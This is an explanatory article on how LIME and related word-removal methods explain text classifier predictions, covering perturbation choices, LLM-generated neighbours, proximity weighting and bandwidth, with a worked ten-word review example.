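# Explaining text classifiers by removing words, and choosing how many words to report

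## What a local explanation of a text classifier is and how one is made

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, positive and negative reviews, or web pages fit and unfit to carry an advertisement. Developers usually train it on documents that people have already labelled. For a new document, the classifier computes a score that represents how likely the document is to belong to a class, then compares the score with a threshold to choose a label. A review that scores 0.65 for "positive" is labelled positive if the threshold is 0.5. Deleting one word may lower the score to 0.60 without changing the label, and explanation by word removal depends largely on such small changes in the score.

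A local explanation gives reasons for one prediction about one document, whereas a global explanation describes how the classifier behaves across a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, called local explanation the most active area of research at the time. Local explanation is more practical for text because a classifier's vocabulary can run from tens of thousands of words to millions. Even a linear classifier, which only adds up one weight per word, has too many weights for anyone to read. Martens and Provost argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* that a list of these weights would also give little insight into an individual decision.

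Martens and Provost studied a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Managers could not responsibly deploy a model that might block many harmless pages for reasons they did not understand. Staff who dealt with customers had to explain why the system had flagged a particular page, and developers needed the exact reasons to correct errors.

An explanation can also reveal a flaw in a classifier that scores well on test data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about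 the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing at random.

### A ten-word example

Take the review "Not bad overall: great acting, slow plot, weak final scene", and a classifier whose whole formula is open to inspection:

P(positive) = 0.30 + 0.35 great + 0.20 (not AND bad) − 0.15 slow − 0.10 weak + 0.05 acting

Each word counts as 1 if the text contains it and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets counts as 1 only if the text contains both "not" and "bad". The full review scores 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65, and a text with no words scores 0.30. The score always stays between 0.05 and 0.90, so it is a valid probability.

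The number of distinct words in a text is usually written d, so d = 10 for this review. A word that occurs several times counts once. A perturbed text is a copy of the original with some words removed (or masked, or replaced). Suppose only "Not bad slow plot" is left. The presence vector z for this text is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which lists the ten words in their original order, with a 1 for each word that remains and a 0 for each word that is gone. The perturbed text's score is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.35. The presence vector treats the text as a bag of words, recording which words it contains but not their order. Ten words allow 1,024 presence vectors, few enough for a short program to score them all.

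In practice the classifier is a black box. The user can query it for a probability, but the explanation method doesn't use its inner workings, so nobody can look up the right answer. In this example the formula is known, so we can check an explanation against it. Four of the ten words ("overall", "plot", "final" and "scene") have no effect, so any weight that an explanation gives them is an error. "Great" adds 0.35 whatever else the text contains. "Not" and "bad" add 0.20 together but nothing when only one of them is present, and no sum of separate weights for the two words can reproduce that exactly.

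Researchers also study explanation methods on classifiers simple enough to understand directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained some of their classifiers to use at most ten words for any one text, so that they knew which words a good explanation ought to recover. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) worked out mathematically how LIME, the best-known method, behaves on linear models and small decision trees, because a method without guarantees on these models would be hard to trust on a large neural network. Failure on a six-word formula is stronger evidence against a method than success is evidence for it, because the formula is an easy test.

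### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the classifier does, and its plausibility is how well it matches what people would consider a good reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction and complained that many papers blur it or never state which of the two they measure.

In the review, how plausible a weight looks can differ from how faithful it is to the classifier. A positive weight for "bad" looks like a mistake, but it is faithful because deleting "bad" from the full text lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.45. A negative weight for "scene" would seem natural, given the complaint about a weak final scene, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier ignores the word.

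Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, it misleads the judge about something with legal consequences. People can't catch the problem by reading explanations carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to notice it would not have needed the explanation.

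Measuring whether explanations help people at their work doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the classifier reached its answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the prediction is correct.

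Faithfulness and plausibility may still tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them for explanations that language models write in sentences. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, and the paper includes a caution about its small sample. Even a well-established correlation would not show whether a particular explanation was faithful.

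A short list of words cannot be completely faithful to a classifier, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separately for different tasks or kinds of input. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means the explanation should match the classifier's behaviour near the text being explained but may be wrong about texts far from it.

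### From single deletions to LIME

An obvious way to measure a word's contribution is to delete it and see how much the score changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe two similar general methods from 2008, which vary one feature at a time and compare the average result with the original prediction. Deleting single words from the review gives contributions of 0.35 for "great", 0.20 for "not", 0.20 for "bad", −0.15 for "slow", −0.10 for "weak" and 0.05 for "acting". These add up to 0.55, but the ten words together raise the score by only 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65. The extra 0.20 arises because deleting either "not" or "bad" removes the whole bonus for "not bad", so the method counts that bonus twice, once for each word.

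Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe the opposite failure. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one value at a time assigns no importance to either. The method would make the same error on a review containing both "great" and "superb" if the classifier raised the score when either word was present. They address this by considering every subset of the features. Ten words have 1,024 subsets and twenty have over a million, so they estimate the answer from a sample.

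Martens and Provost's first working paper on documents, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, dates from March 2011. Their explanation is a set of words whose joint removal changes the predicted class, where every word in the set is needed for the change. They didn't give the words weights because they doubted that anyone could understand a score for each of thousands of words, and thought that even the highest scores would not show which combination of words had led to the decision.

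LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, removes several words at random and repeats this thousands of times. It then fits a simple model to the resulting scores and returns a short list of words with weights. Covert and colleagues later counted 26 methods, including LIME, that work by removing features. They found that the methods differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarize the results as an influence for each feature.

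### LIME's objective and procedure

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, where "model-agnostic" means that the method treats the classifier as a black box. LIME fits a simple model called the surrogate. For text, the surrogate is linear and estimates the classifier's score as a constant plus one number, the word weight, for each word present. LIME shows these weights to the user.

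To choose among possible surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the surrogate g, out of a family G, that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier and L measures how unfaithful the surrogate is to it near the original text:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

For each perturbed text, the sum includes the squared difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's estimate, multiplied by the proximity weight π(z), which is larger for texts closer to the original. The classifier gives "Not bad slow plot" a score of 0.35. If a surrogate estimated 0.45, that text would add 0.01 times its proximity weight to the sum. The bandwidth, a number the user can set, controls how fast the proximity weight falls with distance.

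Ω is a penalty for complexity, and a linear surrogate's complexity is its number of non-zero weights. In LIME for text, the penalty is zero if the surrogate uses K words or fewer and infinite if it uses more, so K is a hard limit. Adding a word within that limit can only reduce L or leave it unchanged, so nothing in the objective favours a list shorter than K, however little the last few words contribute. The textbook chapter *LIME* explains that the program minimises only L and the user has to decide on the complexity in advance.

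Finding the best K words generally requires comparing every possible set of K words. A text with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion possible sets of 10. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore approximate the answer by choosing the words first and then fitting their weights, using the following procedure.

1. **Sample.** Remove words at random from the original to make N perturbed texts, and record the presence vector of each.
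2. **Query.** Run the classifier on every perturbed text and store the probability it returns for the class in question.
3. **Weight.** Give each perturbed text its proximity weight, according to its distance from the original.
4. **Select.** Choose K words that do well at accounting for the scores.
5. **Fit.** Fit the linear surrogate to the scores using only those K words, with the proximity weights deciding how much each perturbed text counts.
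6. **Show.** Present the K words with their weights, largest first regardless of sign, and mark which ones speak for the class and which against it.

The second step takes most of the computing time, because the classifier must run on every perturbed text. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, with N = 5,000.

The procedure returns a list even when no good one exists. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original text, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Presence vectors also don't record word position. ELI5 is another library for explaining classifiers, and its developers warn that a surrogate without this information may fail on a classifier that uses a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end.

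### The software defaults

Most users keep the default settings for this procedure. By default, the LIME package, the original implementation, makes 5,000 perturbed texts, reports up to 10 words and sets the bandwidth to 25. Mathematical papers write this bandwidth as 0.25 because the code multiplies distances by 100, as Mardaoui and Garreau explain. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they found a case where changing it turned a word's weight from negative to positive.

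Other programs offer a method under the same name, but their settings vary. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* keeps all three numbers, Interpreto makes only 100 perturbed texts by default, and ELI5 sets no bandwidth. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 perturbed texts and K = 10 in their simulated experiments, and cut K to 6 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, or vary from text to text, and left the question to future work. For the ten-word review, the default K of 10 leaves nothing out, so K matters only if the user sets it to 9 or below.

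## Removing words to make the perturbed texts

LIME makes its perturbed texts by deleting words at random. The weights that the user sees depend on what counts as one removable piece of text, whether all copies of a word are removed together, how many pieces are removed at once, and what is left in the gaps. LIME has a default for each of these choices.

### The unit of removal

LIME removes whole words by default, splitting the text at spaces and punctuation, though a developer can supply another rule or make every character a unit. Neural classifiers usually process tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, so a method that removes tokens can give separate weights to the pieces of one long name.

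Deleting larger units leaves fewer items to report. The punctuation of the example review divides it into four parts: "Not bad overall", "great acting", "slow plot" and "weak final scene". Deleting one part at a time gives contributions of 0.20, 0.40, −0.15 and −0.10. These add up to 0.35, which is how far the whole review raises the score above 0.30. Single-word deletion gave a larger total because it counted the "not bad" bonus twice, but here the two words are deleted together. Four units also have only 16 combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten words. However, the shorter list doesn't show that "acting" supplies just 0.05 of the 0.40, or that the classifier ignores "final" and "scene".

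In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared tokens with sentences on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four neural classifiers. Their main method was SHAP, which, like LIME, scores texts with parts missing and fits a linear model to the scores. They trained two copies of each classifier that differed only in their random starting values, then explained the same texts with both. With BERT, a widely used neural language model, the explanations from the two copies had the same top quarter of sentences for 53% of the film reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens.

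Having fewer units makes agreement by chance more likely, but not likely enough to explain a figure of 53%. The top quarter of an eight-sentence review is two sentences, and two pairs drawn at random from eight sentences match only once in 28 tries. In a second test, Zafar and colleagues compared the trained classifier with one in which they had randomized some of the layers, reasoning that explanations of a trained and an untrained model ought to differ. The top sentences had nothing in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. But two random pairs from eight sentences have nothing in common 54% of the time, so this result may largely reflect how few sentences there are to choose from. On the Wikipedia articles, the first test had the opposite result, with tokens agreeing better than sentences for all four classifiers.

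SHAP samples at random, so its list can also change when the same user explains the same text twice. Over ten runs, the median overlap between the top quarters of the lists was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. But sentences often had less overlap than tokens when the researchers removed individual tokens and then added up the weights within each sentence. Reporting weights by sentence was therefore not enough to make the list more stable, and whole sentences had to be removed.

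The benefit to readers is less certain. Zafar and colleagues paid crowd workers to label texts with no highlighting, with the top sentences highlighted or with the top words highlighted. The workers labelled 87% of film reviews correctly with no highlighting, 84% with sentences highlighted and 80% with words highlighted. For Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The difference between sentences and words was not statistically significant on either dataset after correction, although they conclude that sentences are significantly easier for people to understand.

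Removing phrases is a compromise between removing single words and removing whole sentences. ELI5 can remove groups of nearby tokens together, but nearby words don't always belong together. In the example review, "overall" and "great" are next to each other but belong to different remarks. Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò (2025), in *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features*, have a program learn the units from data without human labels, and extend this to groups of words. The ideal grouping for the example would join "not" to "bad" and leave the other eight words separate. Choosing it requires knowing which words the classifier combines, which is part of what the user wanted to find out.

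### One copy or every copy

LIME's default is the bag-of-words setting. If "good" appears ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten copies or none, and reports one weight for the word. In the position-aware setting, each copy is a separate unit, so a word can matter the first time it appears but not the second. LIME's documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order, or when the units are characters. DIANNA, which is built on LIME, uses the position-aware setting by default, so two people who think they are running standard LIME can get different lists for the same review.

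Suppose the example review said "great acting, great cast". The example classifier checks only whether "great" is present, so deleting one copy changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the score by 0.35. The bag-of-words setting always deletes the two copies together, so it measures the whole effect. The position-aware setting treats each copy as a separate unit, so it deletes both in only some of the perturbed texts and divides the credit between them.

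The bag-of-words setting gives both copies of "great" one shared weight, so it misleads when a word's position matters to the classifier. Position-aware explanations can show the difference between the copies, but according to ELI5's documentation, they may be noisier and need more perturbed texts.

### How many words to remove

Leave-one-out, the first approach tried on the example review, deletes one word at a time. Each number it gives correctly measures the effect of deleting one word while the other nine stay. The effect of deleting "bad" changes if another word is already missing. Deleting it from the full review lowers the score by 0.20, but deleting it from a copy without "not" does not lower the score.

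Leave-one-out also misses the effect of redundant words, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1". If the review also contained "superb", and the classifier added 0.35 for "great", "superb" or both, leave-one-out would give each word zero. A method has to delete both words from the same copy to find their effect.

As Mardaoui and Garreau describe, LIME makes each perturbed text by drawing a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely, and deleting a random set of s words. For the ten-word review, about 500 of the 5,000 perturbed texts lose one word, about 500 lose two, and so on up to about 500 that lose all ten and are empty. Half of the texts lose more than half of their words. On average the classifier gives them a score of about 0.42, well below the original's 0.65.

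Any given word is missing from 55% of the perturbed texts. For a pair of words such as "not" and "bad", both are missing from 37% of the texts, both are present in 27%, and only one is present in the remaining 37%. In general, the share of texts with both words missing is (d + 1)/3d, and the share with both present is (d − 2)/3d. In the eleven-word review with "great" and "superb", both words are missing from 36% of the texts, and the score falls by 0.35 only in those texts.

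For a text with ten distinct words, 10% of LIME's perturbed texts lose exactly one word, so each of the ten single deletions turns up about 50 times in 5,000. Tossing a coin for each word would be simpler, but only 1% of the texts would lose exactly one word, and about two thirds would lose four, five or six. With 100 distinct words, only about 50 of LIME's 5,000 texts lose exactly one word, so LIME deletes any particular word on its own about once in every two runs. The explanation of a long document therefore depends mostly on copies with large parts missing, even though the proximity weights reduce the influence of the most distant ones.

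ELI5 lets the user set a minimum and a maximum number of deletions. Its documentation suggests a lower maximum to keep the texts closer to the original, instead of making distant texts and then giving them less weight. A low maximum saves queries and keeps the texts readable, but it also makes the method miss redundant words again. With a maximum of one, the method is the same as leave-one-out, and with a maximum of two it would still miss three interchangeable words.

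### What takes the removed word's place

In its bag-of-words setting, LIME deletes words without replacing them. In its position-aware setting, it replaces them with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" or a string the user chooses. ELI5 deletes words by default but can replace them with a placeholder, which keeps the number of tokens the same. Zafar and colleagues used the classifier's unknown token, which stands for any item outside its vocabulary. Other methods use the mask token, a symbol that models like BERT learned to fill in during pretraining.

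Deleting a word joins the words around it, which may create a new statement. Without its first word, the review begins "Bad overall: great acting". The example classifier gives this 0.45, because the "not bad" bonus no longer applies. A classifier that counts "bad overall" as a complaint would give a lower score, and the explanation would attribute the whole drop to the loss of "not". If a placeholder replaces the word instead, the text begins "UNKWORDZ bad overall". A bag-of-words classifier usually skips words outside its vocabulary, so the placeholder has the same effect as deletion. A neural classifier splits "UNKWORDZ" into fragments and processes them with the rest of the text, so the fragments may affect the score.

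Removing a word can also change how much the other words count. Many bag-of-words classifiers use TF-IDF, which gives a word a higher value the more often it occurs in the document and the rarer it is in other documents. The usual version then rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that deleting many words can change this rescaling drastically. If ten words had equal values, each would be 1/√10, or about 0.32. Deleting nine of them would raise the value of the remaining word to 1, about three times what it was.

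### The objection that deleted text is unnatural

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad". Developers train classifiers on natural text, and a classifier trained only on whole sentences may give a fragment a strange score. Such scores do reflect the classifier's actual behaviour, but an explanation built from them describes its behaviour on texts it will rarely receive in use.

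A tutorial, ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, contains an example of an odd score. Its classifier sorts newsgroup posts into four subjects, and the developers delete "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" from a medical post to confirm that these words mattered. Afterwards the classifier gives medicine a probability of 0.376 and Christianity 0.414. Probabilities over four subjects have to add up to 1, so whatever medicine loses must go to the others, whether or not the remaining words have anything to do with religion. (The same difficulty affects tests of explanations that work by deletion.)

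How serious this objection is depends on the classifier. The example formula gives the right sum for any subset of the ten words, natural or not, so deletion does no harm there. The objection is much stronger for a classifier that judges whether sentences are grammatical, because removing random words from an ungrammatical sentence mostly produces other ungrammatical sentences, and the scores may barely change.

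Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, add that short texts have too few subsets to give the surrogate enough to learn from. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, object that the subsets may not represent all of the classes. The five-word review "Slow plot, weak final scene" shows both problems. It has 32 subsets, counting the review itself and the empty text, and the example classifier scores them at 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.30, all below the threshold of 0.5. LIME can still find the right weights for "slow" and "weak", because it fits the scores and doesn't need the label to change. But it can't show what would have made the review positive, because deleting words can't add a word like "great".

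### Filling the gaps with likely words

Input marginalisation avoids leaving a gap where a word is removed. A language model supplies words that could fit in its place, each with a probability. The method puts each candidate into the text, runs the classifier, and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. The removed word's contribution is the difference between the original score and this average.

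In the example review, suppose the language model gives "great" a 40% chance of standing before "acting", and the other candidates don't affect the classifier's score. The average score is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.44. The contribution of "great" is then 0.21, compared with 0.35 under deletion. It is smaller only because the language model often puts "great" back. A word that is completely predictable from its surroundings would have a contribution of zero, however much the classifier relied on it.

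### Generating whole neighbours

Other researchers generate complete new texts near the original, called neighbours. XPROA, one of two methods that Cai and colleagues propose, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and back again. XPROA starts from real texts that the classifier puts in the opposite class. It moves in small steps between the lists for pairs of these texts, then from the points it finds towards the list for the text being explained, turning the lists along the way into sentences. It repeats this with the closest opposite-class texts found so far, then keeps equal numbers of neighbours from each class. The neighbours are useful only if similar texts have similar lists of numbers and the autoencoder can reproduce the original text accurately.

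Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's explanations depended strongly on the autoencoder. They considered this a drawback because the user has to trust a second opaque model to understand the first. Their alternative, XPROB, edits existing texts based on which words tend to occur next to each other, and anyone can inspect how it made a given change.

LLiMe, by Angiulli and colleagues, uses a large language model to generate the perturbed texts. The classifier guides the generation so that the texts cover every class, and they can include words that aren't in the original. LLiMe also returns the edits that would most change the prediction. For "Slow plot, weak final scene", it could generate positive versions, which deleting words never produces.

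Mihaila and colleagues object that free paraphrasing changes vocabulary, grammar and tone at the same time, so a linear surrogate can't separate their effects on the score. LIME-LLM keeps LIME's presence vectors. The program picks a vector, and the language model must keep every word marked 1 exactly as it was and fill the places marked 0. For each explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, writes 20 texts, one per vector. In ten of them it must choose words that preserve the predicted label, and in the other ten, words that push the text towards a different label. Without further instruction, language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when a word like "great" is needed, so the prompt forbids synonyms for important words in the second ten.

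Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2 (sentiment in sentences from film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (grammatical acceptability). They used only texts the classifier had labelled correctly, and left out harmless posts and acceptable sentences. People had marked the words that justified each label. The score in the table is roughly the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one, so random weights would score about 0.5. Of the five methods, only Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's inner workings. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes words in nested groups.

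| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest score on all three datasets. On a second measure, which emphasizes the top of the list more, Integrated Gradients beat LIME-LLM on SST-2 and HateXplain, and Partition SHAP also beat it on SST-2, by 0.455 to 0.425. Both measures compare the weights with words that people chose, so they assess plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as explanation fidelity.

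The LIME results look wrong. Mihaila and colleagues explain LIME's 0.255 on CoLA by saying that broken sentences provide no signal, but Partition SHAP also removes words and scored 0.544. Weights without any signal should score about 0.5, so 0.255 means that LIME ranked the words roughly backwards. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, higher than any score in the table.

Explaining the wrong class would have this effect. LIME explains class 1 unless the user asks for another, class 1 in CoLA is "acceptable", and every CoLA sentence in the test was unacceptable. On SST-2, which has a balanced mix of positive and negative sentences, the same mistake would give a score close to 0.5, and LIME's score is close to that. This explanation is a conjecture based on the scores. The paper also gives LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. Either way, the claimed improvement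 of 34% to 135% over LIME is weak evidence against deletion, and the smaller margin over Partition SHAP is a better guide.

LLiMe's scores in the table come from a rerun by the developers of a competing method. LLiMe scored below 0.5 on every dataset and failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts. Mihaila and colleagues think the language model's safety filters probably blocked the toxic paraphrases.

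### What fluent rewriting costs

Rewriting a text takes longer than deleting words from it, which takes almost no time. LIME-LLM queries the classifier 20 times per explanation, compared with LIME's default of 5,000, but each explanation needs a long answer from a language model. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 23 seconds each. LLiMe made 3,550 calls to its language model and took 11 hours, or more than four minutes per text.

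Twenty texts are also very few for fitting a linear model. The model for the ten-word review has eleven parameters, one per word plus a constant. A sentence with 25 distinct words needs 26, which is more than the number of texts, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution and the weights depend on whatever penalty the fitting procedure applies.

Rewriting the text also changes what a word's weight means. Suppose the example classifier subtracted 0.30 for "terrible", and a language model replaced "great acting" with "terrible acting". The score would fall from 0.65 to 0. The presence vector records only that "great" is missing, so the surrogate would attribute the whole drop to its absence, although 0.30 of it came from the new word. If the language model instead wrote "superb acting", and the classifier added as much for "superb" as for "great", the score would stay the same and "great"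 would seem to have no effect. LIME-LLM prompts for both kinds of replacement, so the weight of "great" depends partly on how many of each there are. The problem is worse when a text has several gaps, because the language model fills them together to produce the requested label.

The choice of language model also affects the score. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.626 to 0.550 on HateXplain. Replacing Claude with Gemini 3 Flash raised the score from 0.626 to 0.659 on HateXplain but lowered it from 0.598 to 0.544 on CoLA. They emphasize that LIME-LLM still beat standard LIME each time. But the classifiers and texts stayed the same, so the changes in score come from the language models that wrote the neighbours.

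Using a language model may also introduce assumptions about which words matter. To change the label, LIME-LLM favors masking words already thought to be important, such as strong sentiment words. Its developers refined the model's instructions on practice examples with marked words, some marked by Claude itself. This probably helps the explanations agree with people's judgments. It is less useful when a user suspects that the classifier relies on something people would overlook, like the message headers that identified the atheism posts, because a method that starts from the expected words is less likely to find others.

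## Weighting the perturbed texts by their closeness to the original

Half of the texts that LIME makes from the example review have lost more than half of their words. One might be "great scene", and we can learn little from its score about how the classifier handles the full review. LIME keeps such texts but gives them a lower proximity weight, which it calculates from the presence vectors.

### Cosine distance on presence vectors

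For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

D(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To get u · v, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the products. The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The original's presence vector consists of d ones, and removing s words leaves d − s of them. The product of the two vectors is therefore d − s, and their lengths are √d and √(d − s). Dividing gives a cosine of √(1 − s/d), so the distance is

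D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

"Not bad slow plot" has lost six of the review's ten words, so its distance from the original is 1 − √0.4, or 0.37.

This formula depends only on the share of distinct words removed. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.20 and deleting "overall" leaves it unchanged, but both deletions give a distance of 0.05. Removing 10 words out of 100 also gives the same distance as removing 1 out of 10.

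### From distance to weight

LIME converts the distance into a weight with an exponential kernel, a function that equals 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly from there. Mardaoui and Garreau write it as

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth. At the default ν of 0.25, "Not bad slow plot" has a weight of 0.34. The table gives the weights for a narrower and a wider bandwidth as well.

| Share of words removed | Distance | Weight, ν = 0.1 | Weight, ν = 0.25 (default) | Weight, ν = 1 |
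|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.000004 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.68 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

At the default bandwidth, texts missing more than half their words carry about 18% of the total weight for a long document and 14% for the ten-word review. Weighting raises the average score of the review's perturbed texts from 0.42 to 0.50. After weighting, the average text is missing a third of its words.

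The weights roughly double the influence of the texts that lost exactly one word, to 22% of the total for the ten-word review but only 2% for a text with 100 distinct words.

ELI5's default rule penalizes heavy deletion less. It weights each text by its cosine similarity to the original, √(1 − s/d), so a text that has lost half its words gets a weight of 0.71 and one that has lost 90% gets 0.32. If the number of deletions is drawn uniformly, texts missing more than half their words would carry about 35% of the weight for a long document, twice their share under LIME's kernel. ELI5 users can add a bandwidth, but according to its documentation, a value as large as 1.0 makes distance irrelevant.

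### The same bandwidth on different scales

The 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues gives the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the factor of 2. The two formulas are equal when σ is √2 times ν, so a ν of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.35. Using σ = 0.25 in the 2016 formula would square every weight in the default column, so a text that had lost half its words would have a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50.

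These conventions, and the software's scaling of distances by 100, are easy to mix up. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) takes σ² = 25 as the default for text and leaves out the scaling. An empty text then has a weight of 0.96, compared with 0.0003 in the software. The paper's finding that LIME's default for text is almost the same as weighting all texts equally therefore applies to a much wider kernel than the software's.

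A width that is too small would do more damage. If the text software really used the width of 0.75 that Mihaila and colleagues report for their LIME baseline, a text missing one word out of ten would have had a weight below one ten-billionth. But they also say they used the default settings, so the number may just be a mistake in the write-up.

### What the bandwidth changes

A very small bandwidth leaves few useful texts. With ν = 0.01, the about 500 copies of the review that lost exactly one word would have a combined proximity weight of about 0.001, and the other 4,500 would add almost nothing. LIME's fitting step includes a ridge penalty, which pulls all the word weights towards zero. This penalty normally has little effect for text, because the proximity weights of 5,000 texts add up to more than 2,000. When they add up to 0.001, the penalty dominates and every word gets a weight close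 to zero.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how the penalty gains influence in the same way for tabular data. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) call the result the paradox of small bandwidth, because a more local explanation should be more faithful. When they set the bandwidth to 0.1 on a wine dataset, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero.

A large bandwidth makes all the texts count equally, so the surrogate describes the classifier's average behaviour over texts with anything from one word to all words missing. For the example review, we can calculate the effect exactly by fitting the surrogate to all possible perturbed texts without a penalty. "Bad" gets a weight of 0.17 at ν = 0.1, 0.13 at the default and 0.10 when ν is very large. As ν shrinks towards zero, the weight approaches 0.20, the effect of deleting "bad" from the full review. The weight falls with bandwidth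 because "bad" helps only when "not" is present, and a larger bandwidth gives more influence to texts that have lost "not". The weight of "great" stays at 0.35 at every bandwidth.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* equates LIME with another known method at each extreme of the bandwidth. As the bandwidth approaches zero, LIME becomes leave-one-out, which the paper supports with calculations but doesn't prove. When the bandwidth grows without limit and every subset of the words is equally likely, LIME gives the Banzhaf value, which is the average effect of deleting a word over all combinations of the others. That average is also 0.10 for "bad".

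In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper found the same pattern with numerical data. When the black box was a linear model, any kernel width above a small minimum recovered the right coefficients. He then used a model in which one feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and no effect beyond it. Only widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the local slope, and wider kernels averaged the two parts. With a more complicated model, the range of good widths was even narrower.

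Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document against the bandwidth ν. The weight was negative when ν was about 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2. Someone using the default bandwidth would conclude that "came" supported the prediction, but could reach the opposite conclusion for the same document and classifier by using a narrower kernel.

This could happen if the example classifier also subtracted 0.15 for "bad" and started from 0.40 instead of 0.30 to keep every score valid. Deleting "bad" from the full review would then lower the score by 0.05, because the lost "not bad" bonus would be larger than the removed penalty. Deleting it from a text without "not" would raise the score by 0.15. The weight of "bad" would be 0.02 at ν = 0.1 and −0.02 at the default. Each sign is correct for a different collection of texts, so a user has to decide how far from the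 original the explanation should apply before choosing between them.

### Attempts to choose the bandwidth

Mardaoui and Garreau found the default kernel width unsatisfactory in many respects. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the best available strategy as trying several settings to see whether the explanations make sense, and warns that this invites error and bias. The strategy also favors explanations that match what the user expects. A user who expects "bad" to count against a review could widen the kernel until it did. BayLIME uses Bayesian statistics to make the explanation less sensitive to the width, but doesn't provide a correct width.

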